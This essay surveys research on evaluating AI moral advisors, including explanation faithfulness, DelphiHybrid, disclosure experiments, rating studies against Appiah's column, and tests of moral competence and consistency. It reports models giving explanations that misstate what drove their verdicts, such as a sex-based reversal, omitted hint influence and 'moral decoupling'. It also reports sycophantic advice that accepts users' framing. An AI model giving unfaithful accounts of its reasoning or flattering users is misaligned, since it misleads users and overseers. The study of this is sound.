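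In one of the dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved into the men. The women survived both times, which suggests that GPT-5.2 chose based on the pedestrians' sex rather than its stated principle. The models answered each question only once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

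A model that answers erratically is hard to predict however accurate its explanations are, so the low score for dilemmas doesn't mean that 94% of the explanations were false. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer, the scores fell by only about 2 to 4 points. Models therefore seem to have some special access to their own reasons, but another model's explanation is nearly as informative.

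Explanations can also leave out the user's influence. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) added hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint about the user's own opinion changed the answer, the model acknowledged it 54% of the time. A cruder keyword count found that models acknowledged hints of all kinds in about 88% of their reasoning but only 29% of their final answers, which are what most users read. These rates are rough, because different ways of scoring the same responses barely agreed about hints of the user's opinion. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) adds that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it. Still, the general picture is fairly settled. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) sums up the research by describing reasoning models as more faithful than others but far from perfect. If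 Greg writes that they have more or less decided to have a baby, this could sway an app's answer, and the app could then explain that answer entirely in terms of emissions.

Lofty moral language is not a good reason to trust a model's explanation either. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sorted more than 600 answers by 13 models into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. The top two stages accounted for 86% of the models' answers, compared with about 20% of people's, and the models' stage hardly varied between dilemmas. So when a model appeals to human dignity, Ann and Greg learn little about why it chose this option, since it would probably have used similar language to defend another. The paper also reports that some models gave high-stage reasons for low-stage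 actions, which it calls "moral decoupling". This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than GPT-5.2's reversal, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same action with reasons from any stage.

An unfaithful argument can still be a good one. If the couple judge the argument only on its merits, it hardly matters whether it produced the verdict. But if they defer to the verdict, or take good reasons as a sign that the app will be right next time, they need to know what actually influenced the verdict. The makers can find out by changing details of the question and running it again. They can only test the details they think of, but the results don't depend on the model's explanation of itself.

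### Delphi's hybrid

Another approach is to build a system whose reasoning people can inspect. Delphi's makers tried this with DelphiHybrid, which combines Delphi's judgements with explicit moral rules. It works in four steps:

1. It breaks the event into parts. GPT-3 paraphrases the description, and a parser splits it into a main event and a secondary one. "Shooting a bear to save your child" becomes "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
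2. It collects judgements. Delphi labels the whole event, each paraphrase and each part as positive, neutral or negative. The system also applies ten moral rules, against killing, causing pain and deceiving among other things. To apply them, it uses a language model called COMET to infer the event's likely causes and effects, then counts the morally important words in the results.
3. It links judgements that conflict. For example, two judgements conflict if they express the same moral idea but carry different labels, or if one implies something that the other rules out.
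4. It finds the most consistent set of judgements, drops the rest and takes a majority vote among those that remain.

The ten rules come from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to describe the morality that thoughtful people already use. Jiang and colleagues chose them to show that the method works and say that other rules could replace them.

The fourth step uses a solver, much like the one Munir and colleagues applied to forum comments, to choose the set of judgements with the most points. Each judgement kept earns points equal to its weight, which is 3 for Delphi's label on the whole event or on a paraphrase of it and 1 for anything else. Each conflicting pair earns one point if at least one of its two judgements is dropped. A judgement with a weight of 3 is therefore worth keeping only if it conflicts with fewer than three of the others kept.

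Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with "mass genocide for greater good", which Delphi alone labelled neutral but the hybrid labelled negative. The hybrid gathered ten more judgements. Four came from Delphi, which labelled two paraphrases and "mass genocide" negative and "achieve a greater good" positive. The other six were negative labels from the rules, two each for killing, impartiality and the overall moral tone of the event. If the neutral label conflicts with, say, both paraphrases and all six rule-based labels, keeping it gains 3 points and loses 8, so the solver drops it.

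Readers can see from the graph of these judgements that Delphi already treated genocide as wrong, even for a greater good, but erred on one particular wording. They can also see that this example didn't need a solver, because nine of the eleven judgements were negative and a simple vote would have given the same answer.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on morally charged questions from the public website, and 2.0% less accurate on Norm Bank questions. The gain probably overstates the benefit, because the team had picked website questions that were hard for Delphi. Almost any change to a system tends to improve its accuracy on questions chosen because it got them wrong.

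Much of the hybrid is still opaque. The graph shows that Delphi labelled "achieve a greater good" positive but not why, because the label comes from a neural network, as do GPT-3's paraphrases and COMET's inferences. The weights are visible, but the team chose the ones that worked best on development examples, and nobody has given a moral reason why Delphi's label for an event should count three times as much as a rule against killing.

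Still, the hybrid calculates its verdict from the judgements in the graph, so the graph shows that last step accurately, whereas a model's prose may not. With a graph of their own case, Ann and Greg could see which judgements the app had kept. If it had dropped "wanting a family is good" because that conflicted with several rules about harm, they would know what to dispute, and the makers could let them change a rule and run the app again.

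### Whether disclosure changes what people do

People may not act on what an advisor discloses. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022), in *Zombies in the Loop?*, varied what they told people about an advisor's training and measured how far they followed its advice. In three online experiments in March 2021, Americans imagined choosing between a friend and a stranger as a recruiter filling a job for which the stranger was better suited, a prosecutor deciding which of two suspicious firms to raid, or a health official allotting a place on a kidney waiting list. The software chose at random whether to advise that favouring the friend was acceptable or unacceptable. The analysis covered the 1,593 people who passed a comprehension check, about 80% of those recruited. The table shows how many leaned towards favouring the friend.

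| Source of the advice | Told it was acceptable | Told it was unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial person | 43% | 23% |
| Algorithm imitating impartial people | 34% | 20% |
| Algorithm with an unknown basis | 32% | 21% |
| Convicted criminal | 27% | 28% |
| Algorithm imitating convicted criminals | 36% | 15% |

Participants ignored the convicted criminal's advice but followed the algorithm that imitated criminals about as much as they followed an impartial person. Hiding what the algorithm was based on made no significant difference. Only about a quarter of participants thought they would have judged differently without the advice, while more than half thought most other participants would have done so.

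The result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that disclosure will protect users, because few warnings could be plainer than "this algorithm imitates convicted criminals". But participants spent about five minutes on an imaginary decision with nothing at stake. Some may have assumed that the algorithm had been checked before it was offered, or that it would copy criminals' opinions but not their selfishness. All three scenarios also involved a conflict between friendship and duty, and people might be more careful about a decision like Ann and Greg's.

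The comparison between the criminal and the algorithm that imitates criminals is also weakened by the lack of random assignment, because the team ran the algorithm's part of that experiment first and the human's part afterwards. Nearly two thirds of the people advised by the criminal were men, compared with two fifths of those advised by the algorithm. Adjusting for this and other differences barely changed the result, but the two groups could have differed in ways that nobody measured.

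The same team later tested whether people respond to reasons. In *Justification optional*, 1,269 participants considered whether to push one person off a bridge to save five. They received advice for or against pushing, with or without an argument, attributed to either ChatGPT or a human moral adviser. Participants accepted the advice no more readily when it came with an argument, whether it was attributed to ChatGPT or the human. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. A 2025 preprint of the study, *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, also considers whether people accept a verdict first and justify it afterwards.

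The study used only this one dilemma and answers ChatGPT gave in December 2022. The choice of dilemma matters because almost no one needs help to see the arguments for and against pushing. Participants learned nothing new from being told that five lives outweigh one, whereas Ann and Greg might learn from an argument that most of the emissions in their forecast come from descendants not yet born. Landes, Francis and Everett also found that good reasons made no difference in more ordinary dilemmas, though absurd ones may have put people off.

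In *AI-Powered Moral Advisors*, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) conclude that responsible use requires digital literacy among users as well as transparency. *Justification optional* adds that users may also need ethical literacy. Both suggestions about literacy are sensible, but these experiments did not test them.

### Transparency for users and for auditors

Ann and Greg will probably ask their question once, and they can act on a disclosure only if it is short and bears on a choice they can make. The line about counting emissions as 4.6 times as serious as missing out on a family meets this standard, unlike a list of 212 articles. The app could also ask how they would weigh the two before it shows them a recommendation, so that they have to use the information to get an answer. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' experiments could use the warning about criminals only to trust the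 advice less, and most of them seem not to have done so.

Outside auditors can use material that a couple would find dull or confusing, such as the full list of sources, the code and the weights, and they can test thousands of variations of a question. Delphi's makers needed thousands of statements about human rights to measure its bias against poor and homeless people, a bias that someone asking about their own life would probably never have noticed. An auditor who learned that an app imitated convicted criminals could refuse to certify it, which would protect people who ignore warnings. Krügel and colleagues note that companies often refuse to reveal how their algorithms work. But a company that won't publish its data could still let auditors inspect the data in confidence.

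Auditors could also check that the app's statements to users are true. They could change Ann and Greg's income to see whether the verdict stays the same, or lower the weight on emissions to see whether the recommendation switches to adoption at 4.6.

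## Whether people's approval shows that advice is good

Even if auditors confirmed all the information the app gives Ann and Greg about itself, that wouldn't show whether its advice is good. Researchers have mostly studied that question by asking people, in one of two ways. In an agreement test, they give a model cases that people have already judged and count how often it reaches the same verdict. In a rating test, they ask people to rate the model's advice, often alongside a human adviser's and without saying which is which.

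As with Delphi, a perfect score on an agreement test would show only that the model can predict people's verdicts. If researchers instead asked readers to rate the advice, top ratings would show only that readers find it useful or trustworthy, depending on the question.

### Agreement with a forum's verdicts

Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of its test examples, but most of those examples were only about a line long. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave seven models 10,826 full posts from the Reddit forum about quarrels. Each model had to choose one of five verdicts: the poster was at fault, the other party was, both were, neither was, or more information was needed.

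The forum blamed only the other party in 76% of the posts, so a program that always gave this answer would match the forum 76% of the time. Sachdeva and van Nuenen therefore used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative when two judges disagree more than chance would predict. A program that always gave the same answer would score slightly below 0. The table shows how closely each model agreed with the forum, and with itself when asked again.

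| Model | Agreement with the forum | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| PaLM 2 Bison | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 7B | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.29 | 0.37 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.52 | 0.71 |

Agreement between any two models was at most 0.33. Some of the disagreement came from the forum's rude name for whoever is at fault, which Mistral seems to have taken literally and hesitated to apply to anyone. Llama 2 blamed the poster in 79% of cases, which looks more like a general tendency than a judgement of each case.

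Disagreement between models can reveal errors even though nobody has an answer key. If one model's verdict is that only the poster was at fault and another's is that only the other party was, at least one verdict is wrong. Matching verdicts could both be wrong in the same way, so an agreement test is better at exposing unreliable advisors than at identifying good ones.

Pooling the models' verdicts brought them closer to the forum's. When more of the seven models blamed the poster, a larger share of commenters did too. But this only makes the pooled verdict a better guide to the forum's opinion, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen note that Reddit's users are mostly young, disproportionately male, liberal or libertarian, and well educated.

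All seven models are long out of date. Newer ones would probably score higher, but their training data may include these posts and the forum's verdicts, so they could be repeating memorised answers. The score also depends on how researchers ask. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* reports that changing the format of the prompt can change a model's verdict on who is at fault, mostly in borderline cases. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise existing evaluations more generally for concentrating on whether models match human judgements.

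### GPT-4 and the Ethicist

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in "The Ethicist", a column in the New York Times. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) compared his answers with GPT-4's on 20 letters published between May and August 2023, too late for that version of the model to have seen them. One letter came from a young couple worried about climate change who wondered whether it was ethical to have biological children.

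The researchers showed GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it could copy his style and length, then had it answer each letter once. Some judges rated individual answers from 1 (not useful at all) to 7 (extremely useful). Others read both answers to a letter and chose the more useful one. None of the judges knew who had written which answer. The table combines the average ratings from the 2023 working paper with the choices reported in the published version, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026).

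| Judges | Rating of Appiah | Rating of GPT-4 | Choices made | Chose GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople recruited online | 5.05 | 5.06 | 517 | 59.6% |
| MBA students | 4.27 | 4.21 | 263 | 51.3% |
| Academics and clergy | 4.94 | 4.92 | 110 | 55.5% |
| All judges | – | – | 890 | 57% |

The 59.6% figure in press summaries, such as the one in Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, covers only the laypeople. The 57% figure covers everyone and is a share of choices, although it appears in the paper's abstract as a share of participants.

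Only the laypeople showed a clear preference of their own. The expert result comes from just 11 people, who made 110 choices between them. Given the paper's margin of error, experts might choose GPT-4 anywhere from about 34% to 75% of the time. The study didn't find that experts prefer Appiah, but it was too small to rule that out.

A follow-up experiment used the same 20 letters and divided 642 people into three groups. The first group saw only the letters and said whether they would prefer advice from a human expert or from an AI such as ChatGPT. They preferred the human 72.6% of the time. The second group read both answers, labelled by author, and chose Appiah's 53.2% of the time. The third group read the answers without labels and chose his 46.3% of the time.

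The first group chose a source, while the other two chose the more useful piece of advice. Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that this difference in questions could explain part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2%. People may also warm to AI advice once they have read it.

The second and third groups answered the same question about identical texts, so the difference of about seven percentage points between them comes from the labels. This is a problem for using ratings to measure quality, because the labels did not make the advice better or worse. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) found a similar effect with much older models. Their participants were less likely to agree with a moral judgement if they believed an AI had written it, whether or not one had.

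On four of the letters, people who read the AI's advice favoured the AI less than the first group, who had seen no advice. These letters were about less emotional matters, such as whether early visitors to a beach can reserve a spot by leaving their things there. Appiah told the letter writers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. Meincke and colleagues noticed this only afterwards, so it needs a proper test, but it suggests that readers don't always prefer the answer that avoids taking a side.

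### Students, strangers and a second comparison with Appiah

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) adapted Alan Turing's test of whether people can tell a machine's answers from a person's. They collected explanations of why ten acts, such as robbing a man at gunpoint or wearing a T-shirt to a funeral, were or weren't wrong. The human explanations were the best of those written by 68 undergraduates on an introductory philosophy course, and the rest were GPT-4's first attempts.

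The 286 participants first compared each pair without knowing that a computer was involved. For each quality, the researchers counted the pairs in which a participant favoured GPT-4 and subtracted those in which the participant favoured the student. Out of ten pairs, GPT-4's median lead was three for intelligence, two each for rationality and agreement, and one each for trustworthiness and virtue. There was no difference in compassion. Participants then learned that a computer had written one answer in each pair and tried to pick it out. They were right between 58% and 82% of the time, depending on the act. GPT-4 therefore failed the original version of the test, possibly because its answers were noticeably more polished.

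Most readers already know that armed robbery is wrong, so their ratings of answers to questions like this mainly reflect how well each writer explained why. The student wrote that the robber acted "just to feed his addiction", whereas GPT-4 mentioned the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". GPT-4's answers were also about a quarter longer on average. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), a published reply, attributes the higher ratings to style. Aharoni and colleagues themselves accept that style and content are hard to separate, because readers use word choice to judge what a writer means.

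Dillion and colleagues ran two studies. In the first, 501 American adults rated moral explanations by GPT-3.5-turbo as slightly more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of other participants. In the second, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from Appiah's column, and they rated the advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, higher than his on almost every measure. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of these columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data. The preprint's title said that GPT-4o "outperforms" an expert ethicist "in providing moral guidance". The published title says only that it rivals one "in perceived moral expertise", which is what the study measured. The Decoder's news report, *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, kept the stronger claim.

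These models are all at least two generations old, and people would probably rate current ones higher. Low approval is therefore unlikely to be the main problem with AI advice.

### Persuasiveness and the cultural average

Appiah exchanged emails with the Wharton researchers about their result. According to Terwiesch, Appiah attributed it to the AI's persuasiveness and to the "cultural average" it had found through its broad training. Either factor could raise an advisor's ratings without improving its judgement.

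An AI advisor can be more popular than human advisors but less accurate. Suppose that 70% of people think a man should tell his wife about an affair that ended years ago, and 30% think he shouldn't. A model that has learned the majority view always tells him to confess, while human advisors are divided in the same proportions as everyone else. A randomly chosen reader agrees with the model 70% of the time, but with a randomly chosen human advisor only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because the model never takes the less popular side. If the minority is right, the model is wrong every time, and the human advisors are wrong 70% of the time.

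In Garcia and colleagues' study, participants agreed with AI answers more often than with human ones in dilemmas such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five people. The effect was clear only for the newer of the two models, which approved of such sacrifices less often than people did. Participants may have agreed with it more because it usually gave the popular answer. The researchers suggest instead that readers may value careful deliberation when the stakes are high, but their experiment can't show which explanation is right.

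*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) reports that a model trained with rewards for the quality of its moral arguments became more decisive and gave more stable verdicts. However, it also accepted the user's framing more often and got worse at identifying the morals of fables. Readers might well have preferred the new version because it sounded more confident.

### From "rated better" to "is better"

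Meincke and colleagues conclude that AI can deliver ethical advice of expert quality. They define quality as perceived usefulness and readers' preferences, so the conclusion follows from their definition. In the ordinary sense of "quality", it needs an extra premise:

1. Readers rate the AI's advice at least as highly as the expert's.
2. Readers' ratings are a reliable guide to which advice is better.
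3. So the AI's advice is probably at least as good as the expert's.

Advice that is agreeable but wrong is a counterexample to the second premise, and advice that at least comes close is easy to find. In one letter to Appiah, a man said he had hidden a trust fund paying $25,000 a month from his spouse, a hard-working doctor. GPT-4's reply described the secret as a breach of trust and pointed out that his spouse might have chosen to work less. It ended by praising his growing honesty and assuring him that his spouse's love was "based on who you are as a person". GPT-4 had no basis for that claim, and the doctor might feel differently after being misled for 15 years. A reader who hasn't heard from the doctor could easily rate the ending as kind and helpful.

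People may also rate advice lower because it is unexpected. *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* reports an experiment in which people found intuitive medical recommendations more credible than counterintuitive ones, whether they came from a nurse or an AI. Yet sound medical advice is often counterintuitive, such as telling someone with back pain to keep moving. Terwiesch and Meincke see a similar danger in averaging ratings. Advice that half the readers rate 7 and half rate 1 averages 4, so it scores below bland advice that everyone rates 5, even if some people need to hear the divisive advice.

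They also suggest that GPT-4's scores may result directly from training that rewards agreeable answers. If so, the comparison is less fair than it looks, because developers had adjusted GPT-4 to produce answers that people rate highly, and then other people rated its answers. This kind of training can produce flattering chatbots like the ones that made people less willing to apologise. Ann and Greg's app could please almost everyone by telling them that their longing for a child and their concern for the planet are both admirable, and that whatever they choose with love will be right. That advice would be false if one of the options were wrong.

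### Why approval still counts for something

Readers' opinions are still some evidence that advice is good. Appiah's reputation as an adviser depends largely on what readers and other philosophers think of his arguments. Anyone who entirely dismisses such opinions when they favour GPT-4 also loses much of the reason for trusting Appiah.

The academics and clergy who compared the answers typically spent 39 minutes on the task, and many told the researchers how hard it was to guess which answers came from the AI. People who think about ethics for a living should notice if an answer ignores an obvious obligation, misunderstands the letter or recommends something cruel, so their approval is decent evidence that GPT-4's answers were mostly free of such faults. It is weaker evidence about mistakes that experts would also make or that nobody could detect from the letter alone. As with Delphi's crowdworkers,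 agreement among readers adds little if they are all responding to the same thing, such as smooth prose.

Researchers could make approval more informative by choosing readers who know different things and giving them time to discuss the answers. Terwiesch and Meincke would have liked to ask the letter writers, but the letters were anonymous. For Ann and Greg's question, the readers might include adoptive parents, people in their sixties who chose not to have children, and a climate scientist. They could read the best objection to each answer before rating it, then rate it again a week later. If they still preferred the app's advice to a thoughtful friend's, Ann and Greg would have a reason to take it seriously, especially if the readers had expected to disagree with it.

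## Testing whether the advisor judges for the right reasons

Even well-chosen readers see only the advice, and two apps can give the same advice for very different reasons. Suppose both tell Ann and Greg to adopt, one because the couple wrote that raising a child matters more to them than a genetic tie, and the other because its training data usually mention adoption with approval. Readers would rate the two answers alike. But if the next couple write that they dread adopting and are considering it only out of guilt, the first app will probably change its advice, while the second will still recommend adoption.

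*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, Nature, 2026) distinguishes moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. Both apps performed well for Ann and Greg, but only one showed any competence. The difference matters most for questions nobody has tested, because a model that reaches right answers for the wrong reasons is unreliable in new or ambiguous situations (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, 2025).

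Psychologists have long known that animals can give right answers for the wrong reasons. Moore and Gottlieb's *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford teaching notes, includes a photograph of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof. Hans was watching the questioner, whose posture changed when the taps reached the right number, so he did well as long as someone in front of him knew the answer.

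Haas and her co-authors describe three obstacles to testing a language model for competence. One, the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without doing any. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked on the paper, told UAB Reporter (2026), a university magazine, that models have in effect memorised the internet, including the standard test questions and the commentary on them. Models are also brittle, and some have given opposite answers to the same question when asked for a short written reply instead of a multiple-choice one.

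Another obstacle is that moral verdicts depend on many features of a situation. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but it is usually fine if it protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model has to take the party into account and ignore the day. The last obstacle is that moral standards vary between cultures and areas of life, which better test questions cannot fix. Haas and her co-authors suggest that different cultures may need separate evaluations.

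They recommend both confirmatory and adversarial tests. A confirmatory test checks for evidence of competence, such as advice that changes when a morally relevant fact changes. An adversarial test is designed to make the model fail, using unfamiliar cases in which imitation would give the wrong answer.

Moore and Gottlieb give a pair of cases that could serve as an adversarial test. A couple want a child, but the husband is infertile and doesn't know it. In one version, his father agrees to help on condition that he sleeps with the wife and she keeps it secret. In the other, his father donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. The family ties are equally unusual in both, so a model that has only learned to associate such ties with scandal may rate both as wrong. A competent model's judgement would reflect the absence of deception in the second case.

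### What existing tests measure

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral abilities of language models. The table shows how many papers did each thing listed, and most did more than one.

| What the evaluation does | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model for verdicts | 68 | 99% |
| Compares verdicts with reference answers | 52 | 75% |
| Checks whether verdicts are consistent | 28 | 41% |
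| Assesses the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Tests moral sensitivity | 23 | 33% |
| Assesses whether verdicts are reasonable | 10 | 15% |
| Tests whether the model knows it needs more information | 3 | 4% |

The survey covers work only up to July 2025. Its main criticism is that all but one of the papers, by its count, used cases in which someone had already picked out the relevant facts. Such cases can hardly measure moral sensitivity, the ability to notice which facts in a situation matter morally, because they contain few other facts. Snoswell and his co-authors compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then marking it on the last 1%.

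A typical test question might be "Is it wrong for a couple who worry about the climate to have a child?" Ann would more likely type a long message about the flat, her sister's twins, a broken boiler, Greg's mother and how tired she and Greg are of discussing the question. She might mention halfway through that Greg has stopped saying what he wants. An advisor that missed this would give poor advice even if it reasoned perfectly about emissions.

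None of the 69 papers checked whether a model's explanations were faithful, meaning that the reasons it gave were the ones that produced its verdict. In most of these tests, an advisor also can't gather missing facts, because it can reply only once to a fixed text.

### Whether a test can have an answer key

Three quarters of the papers mark a model against reference answers, or ground truth. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar think this is a mistake for most moral questions. Their argument has roughly four steps:

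1. Reasonable people disagree about most complex moral questions.
2. Turning their judgements into one reference answer requires an aggregation rule.
3. Different rules give different answers, and there is no way to choose among them.
4. So for most complex moral questions, testers have no single answer against which to mark a model.

This is a good argument against building an answer key by polling people, because it shows that testers can't find the answers to moral questions by combining opinions. Those questions may still have right answers, since people can disagree about a question that has one.

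The argument also doesn't apply to clear cases, since Snoswell and his co-authors exempt "extreme cases" from it. A case can be clear without being extreme. For example, if a man asks whether he may hide his vasectomy from a wife who is trying to conceive with him, hardly anyone would need a vote to mark "yes" as wrong. Testers can therefore keep an answer key for questions like this one and use other methods for the rest.

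For the disputed questions, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar would ask whether the model is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, justifies them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only understandable mistakes. They argue that people expect the same of each other, since disagreement is normal in a free society.

But somebody has to decide where the acceptable range ends, so the method still needs a kind of answer key, with several right answers to each question. For Ann and Greg, these would surely include having a child, adopting and remaining childless. Any of these recommendations would pass, so the test would depend entirely on the app's reasons. The range may also be very wide. Lazar accepts in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that it includes unpleasant views, such as a libertarianism built on selfish non-interference. An app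 that told the couple they owe nothing to people living in 2100 might count as reasonable, though many users would want better advice.

### Finding the facts that matter

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested moral sensitivity by comparing six models from 2024 and early 2025 with people. The models and the people answered the same five questions about each case: which facts were morally relevant, how much weight each should get, why each one mattered, what conclusion to reach, and what further information would help. Other people then read pairs of answers to each question, without knowing their source, and chose the better one.

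The first experiment used 12 short cases from published research and 590 judges. The second used 12 new scenarios and 586 judges. The researchers removed morally loaded words from the new scenarios and surrounded the relevant facts with irrelevant detail. They also added answers by professional philosophers.

The table shows how well the models listed the relevant facts. Each figure is the chance, calculated from the paper's estimates, that a judge would prefer the model's list to a lay person's, so 50% would mean the model and the lay person did equally well. A dash means the experiment found no clear difference.

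| Model | Published cases | New cases with buried facts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |

Four models did better than the lay people on the published cases and none did worse. On the new cases, no model did better than the lay people and three did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did worse at weighting the facts. In the second experiment, there were no clear differences between the models and the lay people in the later steps of giving reasons and reaching a conclusion. So the models' main weakness was in noticing what mattered, which a user who types a long, rambling message relies on them to do.

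The reversal is striking but smaller than it sounds, since even Claude 3.7 Sonnet's list would win about four times in ten. Its cause is also uncertain. The new cases differed from the old ones in wording and irrelevant detail, and they could not have been in the models' training data, any of which could have lowered the scores. The researchers also compared the best of several human answers to each case with each model's first attempt, so the human answers were unusually good.

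The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any of the five questions. This may mean that moral philosophy doesn't help people notice what matters in everyday situations. But the judges were lay people, who may not have recognised what the philosophers added. A test of competence that relies on readers' preferences has some of the same weaknesses as the ratings of Appiah and GPT-4.

In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) tried a version of the test without human judges on eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They had GPT-5.4 write thousands of short cases and kept 1,000, covering matters from family life to the treatment of outsiders. Each model listed the relevant facts in the original case, then in versions that added irrelevant detail, a short emotional story or an unrelated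 chat placed before the case.

A program matched each listed fact with the one closest in meaning on the other list, and the score was the average similarity of these matches. Lists for unrelated cases scored about 0.61, which served as the baseline. The eight models scored between 0.80 and 0.86 on average. A model with half a billion parameters often scored near or below the baseline, so the measure can detect failure. Lazar, who worked on both studies, concludes that moral sensitivity in written cases seems basically solved, but allows that the test may be too easy.

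There are two reasons to think it may be. The first is that the average can hide the loss of a single decisive fact. Suppose a model lists nine relevant facts in Ann's message, including that Greg has stopped saying what he wants. With noise added, it still lists the other eight, which each match at 0.9, but misses the one about Greg, whose nearest match scores only 0.6. The average is still about 0.87, higher than any of the eight models' averages.

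The cases were also easier in one respect than those in the earlier study. The researchers preferred cases that scored highly on a dictionary of morally loaded words, whereas the earlier study had removed such words. A model can find "betrayed" in a page of unrelated text more easily than it can recognise that "she didn't mention the letter" describes a betrayal. The newer models are probably much better than those of early 2025, but this experiment doesn't show that they would now beat people on the harder scenarios.

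A model could list the same facts correctly both times and still reach a different verdict, because it might weigh them differently after reading a sad story. That may be why irrelevant emotional details changed models' verdicts in the earlier research from which this study took its stories.

### Why consistency is not enough

Testers can check consistency without an answer key or judges. Reversing the order of a question's options makes no moral difference, so if the question has one right answer and the model's verdict changes with the order, at least one verdict is wrong. If every question has one right answer, a model that changes its verdict on 14% of them therefore gets at least 7% of its answers wrong across both orders. Even if both options are permissible, a model that firmly recommends one and then the other fails to tell the user that either is acceptable.

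Models have often failed such checks. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers could change when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral views did not hold up, because the way researchers presented the options had affected the results.

Passing the check proves much less than failing it. An app that told every couple to remain childless would never contradict itself, and one that always backed the person asking would give the same answer in either order. Consistency is necessary for good judgement on questions with one right answer, but it sets only an upper limit on how good that judgement can be.

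The experiment in *Consistency Is Not Validity* shows that a model can learn to argue well without learning to judge well. Researchers at Google DeepMind took 156 dilemmas from four classic novels and used a logic program to check that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. A small model, Gemma 4 4B, wrote eight answers to each dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory, such as utilitarianism. The same model then compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better argued, and training rewarded the winning answers.

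| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed with the order of the options, in ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged replies to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Conflicts in which the model sided with whoever was telling the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Replies that accepted the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Fables whose moral the model identified correctly | 56.5% | 53.4% |

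The trained model used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often. In nearly half of cases, it still sided with both parties to the same conflict, depending on who was speaking. It also questioned users' assumptions less often. If Greg asked, "Since one more child makes no difference to the climate, should we have a baby?", a model like this might give a firm answer without examining his claim about the climate. It would pass the consistency check because it would accept that claim in either order.

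Four well-chosen examples in the prompt had a similar but larger effect without any training. They cut order-dependent verdicts to 2.1% but raised acceptance of users' framing to 29%. An app's makers could therefore quickly improve its consistency score while making its advice worse.

The experiment used one small model and trained each of its three variants only once, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger models. The drop in performance on fables is also small, and finding the moral of a fable is closer to reading comprehension than to advising a couple. Still, the result shows that consistency can improve without judgement improving, so an app's makers should report the two separately.

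### Marking the reasoning

Another way to test more than verdicts is to mark the reasoning itself. For *MoReBench*, Chiu and colleagues (2026) had philosophers write a rubric for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas. Each rubric lists points that a good analysis should cover, weighted by importance. Some criteria have negative weights, so a response that meets them loses marks. Another language model marks each criterion as met or not met.

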